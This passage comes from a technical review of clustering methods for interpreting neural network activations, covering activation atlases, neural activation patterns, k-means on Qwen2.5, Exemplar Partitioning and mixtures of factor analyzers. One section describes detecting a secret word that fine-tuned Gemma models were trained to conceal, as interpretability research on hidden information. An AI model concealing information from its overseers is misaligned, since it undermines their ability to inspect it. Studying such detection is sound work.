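where n sets how much the direction matters. If v is (1, 0), the vector (10, 10) has a product of 10 and a cosine of 0.71, while (8, 0) has a product of 8 and a cosine of 1. The product alone favours the first. With n = 1 the scores are 7.1 and 8, which favours the second.

For step 5, the program estimates how much each vector contributed to the score of each class. It multiplies each unit's activation by the rate at which the class score rises with that activation and adds up the results, much as PURE does for the units that feed a neuron. It then averages these contributions over the vectors in the cell. The class scores depend linearly on the activations in the last layer before the classifier, but in earlier layers the calculation is an approximation. Labels in earlier layers can also be fairly arbitrary, because a texture alone is not evidence for any particular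 class.

On the map of a middle layer, animal heads lie near patches of fur, followed by legs and feet, bare ground, beaches and open water. Sand and water are separate in this layer, although both support the class "sandbar", but a single cell combines them in the last layer. Such a sequence may not be a smooth path in activation space, because UMAP preserves only some of the original structure.

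The atlas also suggested mistakes that the network might make. One cell that supports "great white shark" seemed to represent both a shark's teeth and gums and the red stitching on a baseball. Pasting a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark". Ten such patches, tested on 1,000 photographs, changed the answer to the intended class about two times in five. The test also included patches of random noise, to check that the pasted objects were not just covering up the original animal. This is good evidence that some cells reveal associations the network uses, but people picked the promising cells by eye, and other cells did not yield effective patches.

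The grid divides the map with straight lines, regardless of where the vectors cluster. Since UMAP reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, vectors in the same cell may be far apart in the full activation space, while close neighbours may fall in different cells. A cell's average may then represent none of its members well. A k-means cluster can also mix different kinds of activations, but each member is closer to its own centroid than to any other in the full space.

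The atlas's developers tried k-means, spherical k-means and DBSCAN, a predecessor of HDBSCAN. They found the images synthesised from the centroids subjectively worse and harder to interpret. That comparison is about how the images look, so it does not show that grid cells group the activations better. The developers also preferred the grid because a reader can zoom in to smaller cells without the map changing. A poor choice of cell size can hide a feature by averaging it with others, and different UMAP settings can produce a different map.

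### Neural activation patterns

Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, cluster a layer's full activation vectors with HDBSCAN, a density-based method that needs neither the flat map nor a fixed number of clusters. They call each group of inputs a neural activation pattern.

They first summarise each unit's grid of activations, so that a dog on the left of one photograph can match a dog on the right of another. These invented activations of one unit at four locations show how the choice of summary matters.

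| Photograph | Activations | Maximum | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bright spot | 9, 0, 0, 0 | 9 | 2.25 | 3.9 |
| Bright everywhere | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Dim everywhere | 2.25, 2.25, 2.25, 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |

The mean and standard deviation together separate all three photographs, whereas the maximum alone can't separate the first two and the mean alone can't separate the first from the third. Similarly, in an early layer of Inception V3, using the maximum put objects on artificial white backgrounds in the same pattern as photographs that merely contained bright areas. Using the mean split the white backgrounds into three patterns, and adding the standard deviation put most of them in one.

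Summarising activations over locations turns a photograph of a dog beside a violin into one vector that mixes the two. The atlas avoids this by using vectors from single locations, each of which may represent mostly the dog or mostly the violin.

Bäuerle and colleagues then divide each unit's values by its largest absolute value in the dataset, so that a unit with a range of 0 to 10 counts no more than one with a range of 0 to 1. They don't subtract the mean, so that zero still indicates the absence of a feature. But if a unit usually stays between 0 and 1 and reaches 10 on a single photograph, its other values shrink to between 0 and 0.1, and it hardly affects the clusters.

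HDBSCAN clusters the scaled vectors by Euclidean distance, with a minimum cluster size of five. It leaves isolated images unclustered, so the patterns may not cover the whole dataset. In most layers, using more images produced more patterns and finer ones, so the number of patterns in a layer is not fixed.

One pattern in a late layer of a ResNet50 variant consisted of images of people holding fish. Bäuerle and colleagues found that almost all the training photographs of one species, the tench, showed someone holding the fish. The network may therefore have learned to recognise the setting instead of the animal, though the pattern alone isn't enough to confirm this.

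In an informal study, eight machine-learning practitioners gave titles to some of the patterns, and their titles mostly agreed. For a series of patterns from successive layers, for example, most wrote something like "winged animals", then "butterflies", then "yellow butterfly". Patterns in early layers were fewer and harder to interpret. Bäuerle and colleagues suggest that photographs rarely share a combination of low-level features, since two pictures of dogs can differ in every colour and line.

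### Splitting a language model's activations

In a 2026 study, a researcher applied k-means to 25 million activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model from Alibaba. The researcher knew of no earlier work that used clustering to look for features in language models, although *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* had done so in 2022.

The activations came from the residual stream after layer 20. The residual stream is a running vector at each token to which every layer adds its output, so its entries are not the activations of MLP neurons. The researcher sampled 50,000 documents from the Pile, dropped those shorter than 512 tokens, cut the rest to that length and left out the first token of each.

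1. Subtract the mean from each vector and scale the result to length 1.
2. Run k-means with 64 clusters on a random sample of one million vectors.
3. Split each cluster in two with k-means, using only the vectors already in it. Do this five times, which gives 2,048 clusters.
4. Assign each of the 25 million vectors to the nearest of the 2,048 centroids.

Splitting in stages takes much less computation than forming all 2,048 clusters at once. One pass of k-means at every level compares each sampled vector with 64 centroids and then with two at each of five splits, for a total of 74 instead of 2,048. But later splits can't correct a bad early one, and every broad cluster is divided into exactly 32 parts, however varied its vectors are.

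Many of the clusters are easy to recognise. The first 64 include groups for adjectives, verbs, nouns, place names, biomedical terms and drug codes. The noun cluster splits into physical and abstract things, then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. The word "in" has several clusters, including separate ones for its use after a verb, in medical texts and at the start of a sentence. Other splits make little sense. For example, when the verb cluster divides, "is", "was", "are" and "be" appear on both sides.

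#### The judge's test

To measure how coherent the clusters were, the researcher gave a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two sets of 20 text excerpts with one token marked in each. The real set held the 20 examples closest to one cluster's centroid, without duplicates. The decoy set held one example from each of 20 other clusters. The judge had to pick the real set, so random guessing would be right half the time.

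In 500 trials at each level of the tree, the judge was right about 97% of the time. Accuracy was already almost perfect with 64 clusters and rose only slightly with more. In 500 trials on an SAE with 65,536 directions, trained on the same layer, the judge was right about 79% of the time, a gap too large to be due to chance.

The researcher names a different explanation, which is that the clusters had far more examples to choose from.

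| | 64 clusters | SAE directions |
|---|---|---|
| Activations available | 10.32 million | 2.55 million |
| Average per cluster or direction | 161,000 | 39 |
| Share that the top 20 represent | 0.01% | 51% |

The judge therefore saw only the most typical members of each cluster, but about half of the examples that activated an average SAE direction, including weak activations that often have no clear theme. Even with 2,048 clusters, the same pool would supply about 5,000 candidates per cluster, and the top 20 would be only 0.4% of them. A fairer test would draw 39 random members of each cluster and show the judge the 20 closest to the centroid. Without that test, the gap between 97% and 79% is not evidence that clusters are more coherent than SAE directions.

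The 97% is also easier to reach than it may seem. A method that put every "in" in one group and every "was" in another would probably do as well, because the judge could look for the set in which the marked tokens are all the same. Comparing the clusters with such a grouping would show whether they capture more than the token's identity. The separate clusters for "in" suggest that some do, but the researcher found those examples by browsing.

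Comparing the clusters with those from an untrained network is also important. In *Explaining the Impact of Training on Vision Models via Activation Clustering*, Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) cluster the activations at all locations of a single photograph, which divides the photograph into regions that the network processes similarly. They then check how often the best-matching region overlaps a real object closely enough. On one standard test, this happened in 69% of cases with a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and in 45% with the same network before training. A method that uses only the pixels did about as well as the untrained network. A large part of the apparent success therefore came from the photographs and from choosing the best region afterwards.

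The same could be true of text. Every occurrence of a token enters a language model as the same vector, so even an untrained model's activations should cluster by token to some extent. The Qwen researcher leaves untrained models for later work, along with the question of whether the clusters stay the same when k-means starts from different random points.

#### Replacing an activation with a centroid

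The last experiment tested whether the centroids affect what the model writes. The researcher replaced the activation a at the last token of a prompt with

a′ = μ + ‖a − μ‖ × c/‖c‖,

where μ is the dataset's mean and c is the centroid of the chosen cluster. The new vector has the centroid's direction but keeps the original's distance from the mean. If μ is (10, 10), a is (13, 14) and c points along (1, 0), the distance is 5 and the new vector is (15, 10).

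In one example, the prompt was code ending with "import java", which the model normally continued with the name of a package in the "java" family. When the researcher patched in the centroid of a cluster for the token "org" in similar lines of code, the model continued with packages whose names begin with "org". In the other example, the prompt stopped mid-sentence at the word "was". When the researcher patched in the centroid for full stops at the ends of sentences, the model wrote a capital letter, as if starting a new sentence.

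These examples show that a centroid can substitute for a real activation, even though the model may never produce that exact vector. They are weaker evidence that the cluster corresponds to a particular feature, because the patch replaces the whole vector. It removes all the information in the layer's activation at that token and inserts everything the cluster's members have in common. A real activation from the token "org" would probably have had the same effect without any clustering.

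Two successes also don't show how often this works. A larger test could apply many centroids to many prompts and compare each centroid's effect with that of a point the same distance from the mean in a random direction. It could also compare each centroid with that of the neighbouring cluster from the last split. If both led to the same continuations, there would be little reason to treat the two clusters as different features.

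## Regions built from exemplars and from local shape

A centroid can be a vector that the network never produces, like the average of the toy table's dogs and violins. It also doesn't show how the members of its cluster differ. Suppose one cluster contains (4, 5) and (6, 5), and another contains (5, 4) and (5, 6). Both have the centroid (5, 5), although the first varies only on unit 1 and the second only on unit 2.

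Rumbelow's Exemplar Partitioning builds each region of activation space around an exemplar, which is an activation vector the network actually produced. Mixtures of factor analyzers still use centroids, but they also give each cluster its own directions of variation.

### Building regions around exemplars

Exemplar Partitioning uses an old procedure called the leader algorithm. As R Documentation's *leader {probout}* describes it, the user chooses a radius and the program goes through the data once. If an observation is within the radius of an existing leader, it joins the nearest one. Otherwise it becomes a new leader.

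Some versions of the algorithm represent a cluster by the running mean of its members instead. Suppose the radius is 3 and the observations arrive in the order 0, 2, 4, 5, 5.5. The 2 joins the 0 and moves the mean to 1. The 4 is then just close enough to join, which moves the mean to 2, and the 5 and 5.5 join after it. All five numbers end up in one cluster with a mean of 3.3, so the 0 is now outside the radius. According to the documentation of one such version on CRAN, the main archive of packages for the R language, clusters can grow slightly beyond the chosen radius. Rumbelow found a worse problem with language models, where the moving means often converged on the mean of the whole dataset, producing huge regions that absorbed most of the activations.

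With leaders that stay in place, the same numbers form two groups, one around 0 (0 and 2) and one around 4 (4, 5 and 5.5). But the result depends on the order of the numbers. If the 2 came first, its group would include the 0, 4 and 5, leaving the 5.5 on its own.

Exemplar Partitioning applies this procedure to activation vectors in four steps.

1. Take a sample of activations, centre them and scale them to length 1. Measure the cosine distance between pairs of vectors in each batch and set the radius at a chosen percentile, p, averaged over the batches. With p = 10, about a tenth of the pairs are closer together than the radius.
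2. Read through the dataset, centring and scaling each new vector in the same way. If its nearest exemplar is within the radius, add the vector to that region.
3. If no exemplar is near enough, make the vector a new exemplar. It never moves.
4. Stop after the first full batch that produces no new exemplar.

The user therefore sets a resolution, through p, rather than a number of clusters. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, p = 10 produced 203 regions after 344,000 tokens of the Pile, and p = 1 produced 20,295 regions after 15 million. The choice of p is still arbitrary, so Rumbelow builds dictionaries of regions at several values and compares them.

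Once the dictionary is complete, every new vector belongs to its nearest exemplar, even if that exemplar is outside the radius. Some earlier vectors would change region if the program read them again. In the example where the 2 came first, the 4 joined it, but the 4 is closer to the later exemplar at 5.5.

The stopping rule is quite loose. A batch usually contains 16,384 vectors. If one vector in 16,384 would start a new region, and the vectors were independent, 37% of batches would contain no such vector. The program could easily stop before finding most of the rare regions. Rumbelow acknowledges that later inputs can create new regions and has not tested a longer wait.

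This also makes the final number of regions hard to interpret. At layer 20, with p = 8, chat transcripts produced 89 regions, mathematics problems 54 and computer code 42. The model may use more distinct regions for chat, as Rumbelow suggests, but the program also read twice as many activations for chat as for code before it stopped. The batches were smaller than usual because the texts were short.

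Each exemplar comes with the prompt that produced it. A researcher can run that prompt through another layer or model and see which region its activation falls in there. This makes it possible to compare dictionaries whose vectors have different lengths. A k-means centroid has no prompt, but the prompt behind the nearest real activation could be used instead.

### Using regions to detect concepts

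Rumbelow tested the regions on AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has 500 concepts, such as "biographical information about a person". Each concept has 144 training texts and 72 test texts, half of which contain the concept.

For each region, the program stores the exemplar and the mean direction of the members, so either can represent the region. A text's score for a region is the highest cosine similarity between the region's representative and the activation at any of the text's tokens. For each concept, Rumbelow picked the region whose scores best separated training texts with the concept from those without it, then used only that region on the test texts. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

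These are the averages for layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B.

| p | Regions | AUROC with region means | AUROC with exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18,674 | 0.930 | 0.914 |
| 1 | 5,796 | 0.937 | 0.832 |
| 2 | 2,037 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 4 | 686 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 8 | 226 | 0.889 | 0.866 |

The best SAE baseline, which chooses one of 16,384 SAE directions for each concept in the same way, scored 0.911. Fitting a new direction to the labelled activations scored 0.946.

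The means did better than the exemplars at every resolution. An exemplar is the first vector to arrive in its region, so it may be unusual, while averaging removes much of what is peculiar to each member. The network may never produce the mean, but that doesn't seem to matter for detecting concepts. Fixed exemplars may still be useful for building the regions, since moving means failed at that stage.

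The 0.937 figure is slightly inflated because it is the best of ten results on the test texts. Still, four of the five dictionaries beat the SAE baseline when represented by their means, even though the SAE had the advantage that the 500 concepts came from written descriptions of its own directions.

However, a supervised classifier that used only the words in each text scored 0.931. The benchmark therefore gives little evidence that the regions capture more than vocabulary, although the classifier used the labels to fit its weights, while Exemplar Partitioning used them only to choose a region.

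A region can also score well without corresponding to the concept. With p = 8 there were only 226 regions for 500 concepts, so many concepts must have shared a region, yet the average score was still 0.889. A region for computer code in general could separate both texts about debugging and texts about databases from ordinary prose. A harder test would check whether each region separates its concept from closely related ones.

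The clearest advantage is that the dictionary needs far fewer tokens. With p = 1, it used 3.6 million, about 1,100 times fewer than the SAE. Rumbelow notes that this isn't a direct comparison of computation, because the program must also measure distances to the exemplars. But comparing one vector of 2,304 numbers with 5,796 exemplars takes about 27 million operations, less than 1% of what it takes to run the model on a token.

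### Changing the order of the data

To see how much the order of the data matters, Rumbelow shuffled the data and built five dictionaries at each of three resolutions. For each pair of dictionaries, a matching algorithm paired their regions one to one so that the means of paired regions were as similar as possible. A region's stability is its average cosine similarity to its partners.

Rumbelow predicts this stability from a single dictionary with the formula

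D = log₁₀(n × c²),

where n is the number of vectors in the region and c is their coherence, the length of the average of the scaled vectors. Coherence is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and close to 0 if they point in very different directions. A region with 1,000 members and a coherence of 0.5 has D = 2.4. With a coherence of 0.1, D falls to 1, and a tight region with five members and a coherence of 0.9 has D = 0.6.

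The rank correlation between D and stability was about 0.68 at each resolution. Regions in the top fifth by D had an average stability of 0.80 to 0.83, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for those in the bottom fifth. Most of D's predictive power comes from the number of members, which alone gives a correlation of 0.62 to 0.65. A researcher can use D to set aside the regions that are least likely to reappear.

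Even the most stable regions changed noticeably. A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, and 0.6 to 53 degrees. A match of 0.6 is also hard to judge, because the matching procedure selects similar pairs and would find some even between unrelated dictionaries. Matching against a dictionary built from randomised activations would provide a baseline.

### Finding a hidden word

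In another experiment, Rumbelow looked for information that a model was hiding. Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues had trained 21 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a game in which the model gives clues about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.

For each version, Rumbelow built a dictionary from 500 transcripts, using the activations at two formatting tokens that open each of the model's turns. Rumbelow then ran the original Gemma model on the same transcripts. Any region that contained activations from the trained version but none from the original became a candidate. To interpret a candidate, Rumbelow ranked every token in the model's vocabulary by how closely its vector matched the region's mean.

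In 17 of the 21 versions, at least one candidate had the secret word among its top four tokens, and in 12 of those the word came first. For "book" and "song", the top tokens were related words such as "novels" and "musicians". Counting these two as successes brings the total to 19, and only "rock" and "salt" failed. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so this many matches are very unlikely to be due to chance.

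But Rumbelow chose the best candidate for each version by looking for the known word. Someone who didn't know the word would need another way to choose. When Rumbelow considered only the two regions with the largest surplus of activations from the trained version, the word was among the top four tokens in 13 cases. Rumbelow also had a second model guess the word. Giving it the tokens from the top region improved its guesses for "gold", "smile" and "moon" but worsened them for "chair", where the region's tokens were "Sure" and "OK", and for "flag", where it often guessed "banner".

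The result also depends on the layer. The word "gold" was at or near the top of its ranking in layers 28, 32 and 36, but below 8,000th in layers 20 and 24.

A simpler method might have found many of the same words. In 13 of the versions, the region that revealed the word or a related one contained at least 240 activations, so the average difference between the two models' activations might have revealed the word without clustering. Clustering should help most when only a few activations carry the word, as with "cloud", whose region had five. But someone who didn't already know the word would be most likely to overlook regions that small.

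### What a region leaves out

Recording only the nearest exemplar discards the differences between activations in the same region. Rumbelow measured part of this loss by training classifiers to recognise properties of a text, such as its topic or sentiment. The classifiers were right 95.9% of the time when given each text's average activations, but 78.6% of the time when given only the share of its tokens that fell in each of 203 regions.

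Using 20,295 regions raised this to about 87%, so a hundredfold increase in regions recovered roughly half of the loss. Adding regions is inefficient partly because a region has to split again for each combination of features. The alternative is to keep fewer regions and describe the variation inside them.

### Giving each cluster its own directions

Ghahramani and Hinton (1996), in *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, described a model that clusters data and finds the main directions of variation within each cluster at the same time. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied it to language models. For an activation vector x in cluster k, the model assumes that

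x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε.

Here μₖ is the cluster's centroid, and the columns of the matrix Wₖ are the directions along which its members vary. The vector z gives a member's position along each direction, and ε is noise, independent for each unit. In this model, z and ε follow normal distributions, so each cluster is a cloud of points stretched along its own directions.

Restricting the stretching to a few directions keeps the model small. In a layer with 4,096 units, describing how every pair of units varies together would take 8.4 million numbers for each cluster, while describing ten directions takes only 40,960.

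Unlike k-means, the model gives each vector a share in every cluster. The share of cluster k is

rₖ(x) = πₖpₖ(x) / Σⱼ πⱼpⱼ(x),

where pₖ(x) is the probability density of cluster k at x and πₖ is the cluster's overall weight. Suppose x is (8, 6.5) and there are two equally weighted clusters, each with one direction and a noise variance of 1 on both units. The best estimate of z is then W·(x − μ) / (1 + W·W).

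| | Cluster A | Cluster B |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid, μ | (5, 5) | (8, 4) |
| Direction, W | (2, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Squared distance from x to the centroid | 11.25 | 6.25 |
| Estimated z | 1 | 0 |
| μ + Wz | (7, 7) | (8, 4) |
| Remainder | (1, −0.5) | (0, 2.5) |
| Share of x | 85% | 15% |

k-means would put x in cluster B, whose centroid is closer. The mixture gives most of x to cluster A, because A's members often vary along (2, 2) and x lies close to that line. It breaks x down into the centroid (5, 5), the offset (2, 2) and a small remainder. Weighting the two clusters' estimates by their shares gives a reconstruction of (7.15, 6.54).

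When a cluster has several directions, only the space they span has a fixed meaning. Rotating the directions within that space and adjusting z to match leaves the model unchanged, so there is no unique "direction 1" to interpret.

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 mixtures on the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, one for each combination of two layers per model and three cluster counts (1,000, 8,000 and 32,000). Each cluster had ten directions, and each mixture used 100 million activations from the Pile. They ran k-means on a sample of four million activations to set the initial centroids, and set the initial directions randomly. Gradient descent then adjusted all the parameters together to make the activations as probable as possible.

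The table gives the average squared error when each method reconstructs activations from Wikipedia text.

| Method | Gemma, layer 6 | Gemma, layer 18 | Llama, layer 8 | Llama, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means, 8,000 clusters | 1.265 | 6.622 | 0.006 | 0.074 |
| k-means, 32,000 clusters | 1.104 | 5.966 | 0.005 | 0.066 |
| Mixture, 1,000 clusters | 1.098 | 5.430 | 0.005 | 0.064 |
| Mixture, 32,000 clusters | 0.800 | 4.477 | 0.004 | 0.045 |
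| SAE | 0.592 | 4.595 | 0.023 | 0.038 |

The mixture with 1,000 clusters stores 11,000 vectors (1,000 centroids and 10,000 directions) but does at least as well as k-means with 32,000 centroids. The mixture does use ten extra numbers to describe each activation, but the result is still good evidence that a cluster's members vary in a structured way that the centroid doesn't capture. The largest mixture had lower error than the SAE in two of the four layers and higher error in the other two.

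### Narrow and broad clusters

Some clusters were narrow, containing little more than one word in different contexts, while others covered a broad subject such as emotions or films. GPT-5-mini labelled a sample of clusters as narrow or broad, based on 25 texts from each. Narrow clusters were more common in larger mixtures. Most of Gemma's clusters were narrow in the larger mixtures, while most of Llama's were broad even in the mixture of 32,000. Three people also labelled 29 clusters, and they agreed with one another and with GPT-5-mini on every one, so the distinction seems reliable.

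The directions often separated different uses of a word or branches of a subject. One narrow cluster in Llama contained the word "National". Moving an activation along one of its directions promoted words such as "League" and "Hockey" as the next token, and moving it along another promoted "Committee" and "Congress". In a cluster for types of fiction, the directions promoted words for fantasy, television series and crime stories.

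Shafran and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini label the directions as mainly about meaning or mainly about grammar and form. Directions in broad clusters were more often about meaning. Those labels are less reliable, because people agreed only weakly about them (average kappa was 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

They then compared how much of each decomposition people could understand. For 50 activations per method, they added up the lengths of the parts that had an understandable connection to the text and divided by the total length of all the parts, which gave 96% for the mixtures and 29% for SAEs. The standards differed, though. An SAE direction counted only if its Neuronpedia description was relevant to the text, so a poor description lowered the SAE score. A mixture's local offset counted if the activation's nearest neighbours within the cluster shared a concept that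 the farthest members lacked. Each mixture decomposition also had only two parts, so one favourable judgement could account for most of the score.

### Locating and changing information

A decomposition is more useful if its parts correspond to information the model uses. Shafran and colleagues tested this with two sets of tasks from the MIB benchmark. One, RAVEL, concerns facts about places, such as the continent a city is in. If a method has isolated the part of the activation that represents the continent, changing that part should change the model's answer about the continent but not its other answers. The other, MCQA, applies the same test to the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

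For each task, a program learned which parts of the decomposition to change. These are the percentages of successful changes.

| Task | Model | PCA | SAE | Mixture | Selected units | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Gemma | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Continent | Llama | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Language | Gemma | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Language | Llama | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
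| Country | Gemma | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Country | Llama | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Answer position | Gemma | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Answer position | Llama | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

"Selected units" means choosing among the layer's own units, and DAS learns new directions from the task's labels. The mixtures beat the SAEs on every task and came close to DAS on most RAVEL tasks.

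Part of the advantage over SAEs may come from the training data. Shafran and colleagues trained new mixtures on the benchmark's own training texts, while the SAEs were trained on general text. The mixtures had between 25 and 250 clusters, and the paper reported the best of several settings.

Further tests on Gemma compared the full mixture with its centroids alone and with a single factor analyzer, which has one set of directions for all the data and no clusters. On RAVEL, all three scored almost the same, so there is no evidence from RAVEL that a model needs both clusters and directions. For the answer position, the full mixture scored 80%, compared with 39% for the centroids alone and 35% for the single factor analyzer.

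Shafran and colleagues take the result on answer position as support for local directions. But PCA, like the single factor analyzer, uses one set of directions for all the data, and it scored 77.9% on Gemma and beat the mixture on Llama. The single factor analyzer may have failed because it had only as many directions as one cluster of the mixture. A fairer test would give it as many as the whole mixture, or as many as the number of units allows.

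The other experiment tested whether the centroids could steer what a model writes. While the model continued the words "I think that", the researchers replaced its activation x with

(1 − α)x + αμ,

which moves x part of the way towards a centroid. With α = 0.4, for example, the new activation is 60% of the old one plus 40% of the centroid. For SAEs, they added a multiple of the chosen direction instead. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the cluster's or direction's description and for how fluent it was. The final score combines the two ratings, using the best strength for each centroid or direction.

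On Gemma, the median score for the centroids was about twice that for SAE directions. On Llama, it was about a third higher, and the result was weaker in the earlier layer. The text produced with centroids matched their descriptions better but was slightly less fluent. Telling the model to discuss the concept worked better than either method.

In a preliminary test on 100 clusters and 100 SAE directions, the average scores were low, at 0.24 and 0.195 out of 2 respectively. Each method was also scored against its own descriptions, so an inaccurate description of an SAE direction would lower the score even if the direction had a strong and consistent effect. Because the experiment used only the centroids, it didn't test whether modelling the variation around them helped. Steering with ordinary k-means centroids would be the obvious comparison.

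### Starting a model from centroids

Shafran and colleagues began training the mixtures from k-means centroids because this worked better than the two alternatives they tested with the other settings unchanged. Training from k-means centroids took 28,008 steps. Training from random vectors took 38,880 steps and often ended with a poor fit. Training from randomly chosen activations took only 26,136 steps, but the fit was worse than with k-means. Running k-means also takes time, so random activations may be more practical for very large datasets.

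The starting point also matters for related methods. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups the directions of an SAE to find sets that might jointly represent one variable. It uses k-subspace clustering, which represents each cluster by a small set of directions instead of a centroid. Starting the algorithm from directions that are as spread out as possible improved convergence substantially over a random start.

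Centroids can also help to train the SAE itself. Two SAEs trained on the same data can learn quite different directions. To address this, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tied the directions to the data. They reduced an image model's activations to 32,000 k-means centroids and required every SAE direction to be a weighted average of them, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. A relaxed version allows small departures from this rule.

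On DINOv2, the relaxed version raised the average cosine similarity between matched directions in different runs from 0.54 to 0.93, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. Its directions were also much closer to real activations. The rule alone doesn't guarantee this, because an equal average of the toy table's dog and violin centroids would satisfy it but be far from every photograph's activation.

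Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the runs agreed because of their shared starting point, not the rule. In the published code, every run starts with the same centroids as its directions, so the runs agree perfectly before training. To test this, they started an ordinary SAE from the same centroids, without the rule. The table shows the average cosine distance between matched directions from two runs, where lower means closer agreement, and the share of variance that the SAE reconstructs.

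| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | Variance, DINOv2 | Variance, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 | 57% | 94% |
| Archetypal, centroid start | 0.243 | 0.170 | 54% | 76% |
| Ordinary, centroid start | 0.068 | 0.112 | 57% | 91% |

The ordinary SAE with the centroid start agreed best, so the rule wasn't necessary for agreement. Brzozowski and Chung also gave each archetypal run a different random start. The distance between two runs on Pythia-160M fell from 0.88 to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, while ordinary SAEs reached about 0.17. The rule therefore seemed to slow the runs' convergence.

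Researchers often treat a direction that reappears in several runs as more likely to be a real feature. But if the runs start from the same initialisation, the direction may reappear only because training never moved it far. Rerunning k-means from a different random start for each SAE would be a better test. If the SAEs then ended up closer together than their initial centroids were, the agreement would have come from training.

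Brzozowski and Chung tested DINOv2 only on photographs of rabbits and Pythia-160M at only one layer, and they didn't vary the training settings. Their criticism also doesn't rule out other benefits of the rule. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked whether each kind of object had its own direction. On DINOv2, archetypal SAEs were correct about 95% of the time, compared with 81% for an ordinary SAE and 77% for k-means. An ordinary SAE that starts from the centroids would be a useful comparison on this test too.

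## When a cluster matches a distributed feature

Researchers who cluster activations often hope that a cluster will reveal a distributed feature, as the dog cluster does in the toy table, where no single unit picks out the dogs. Reading a cluster this way rests on three premises:

- inputs that share the feature lie close together in activation space;
- inputs that lack it lie elsewhere;
- the network uses the difference.

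The premises about distance hold in the toy table partly because each photograph shows only one thing. Activations in a real network usually combine several features, and the strongest features largely determine which activations are close together.

### Seventeen directions or a hundred cells

Suppose a layer represents colour words by their colour (ten options), their language (French or English) and their grammatical role (five options). Each option has its own direction of length 1, and all 17 directions are at right angles to each other. A word's activation vector is 10 times its colour direction, plus 4 times its language direction, plus 2 times its role direction.

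Two words that differ only in colour, such as the French words for "red" and "blue", then have a squared distance of 10² + 10² = 200. A difference in language adds 32 and a difference in role adds 8, so a French and an English word for "red" in different roles have a squared distance of only 40. French words don't lie close together, and English words lie among them, so both premises about distance fail for language. Yet subtracting the English direction from the French one gives a single direction that separates the languages perfectly.

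The table shows how well different groupings fit these activations if all the combinations are equally common. k-means searches for the grouping with the lowest error.

| Clusters | Grouping | Average squared distance to the centroid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything together | 101.2 |
| 2 | By language | 93.2 |
| 2 | Five colours in each cluster | 91.2 |
| 5 | By role | 98.0 |
| 5 | Two colours in each cluster | 61.2 |
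| 10 | By colour | 11.2 |
| 20 | By colour and language | 3.2 |
| 100 | By colour, language and role | 0 |

Even with two clusters, an arbitrary division of the colours fits better than a division by language. The best of these groupings don't divide by role until they have separated both colour and language. Separating all three features takes 10 × 2 × 5 = 100 clusters, one for each combination, whereas 10 + 2 + 5 = 17 directions describe the same activations. Adding a feature with 20 options would require 2,000 clusters but only 37 directions.

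No single cell corresponds to French, because French words are spread across 50 of the 100 cells. Someone who knew which 50 could subtract the average of the English centroids from the average of the French ones. The colours and roles would cancel, leaving exactly the language direction. Clustering keeps this information but doesn't show which cells to combine.

A cluster is most likely to match a distributed feature when that feature has a larger weight than the others. For example, if language had a weight of 10 and colour a weight of 4, two clusters would separate French from English.

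*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) describes the advantage of shared directions more formally. With d centroids, k-means divides activation space into d regions. An SAE with d directions, exactly K of them active at once, can divide it into as many regions as there are ways to choose K directions from d. With 17 directions and three active, that is 680 regions, including the 100 needed here.

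However, an SAE may not learn the 17 separate directions. If training penalises the sum of the strengths, representing a word by its colour, language and role gives a penalty of 10 + 4 + 2 = 16. A single direction for the whole combination would have a strength of √(100 + 16 + 4), or about 11, so using it would lower the penalty. An SAE with enough directions could end up with a separate one for each of the 100 cells, much like k-means.

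Other methods for finding directions can also miss some of the underlying features. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built an artificial layer of 28 edge detectors that varied in the spacing of the edges, their angle, and whether they ran from dark to light or light to dark. They looked for directions along which the layer's activations varied, then synthesised images for points along each one. Independent component analysis (ICA), which finds statistically independent directions, recovered all three properties. PCA missed the angle, which Dey and colleagues suggest is because its directions must be perpendicular to each other. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which allows only positive combinations, recovered none of the properties. Dey and colleagues judged the images by eye and knew which properties to look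 for, so finding unknown features this way would be harder.

### Colour pairs in Gemma

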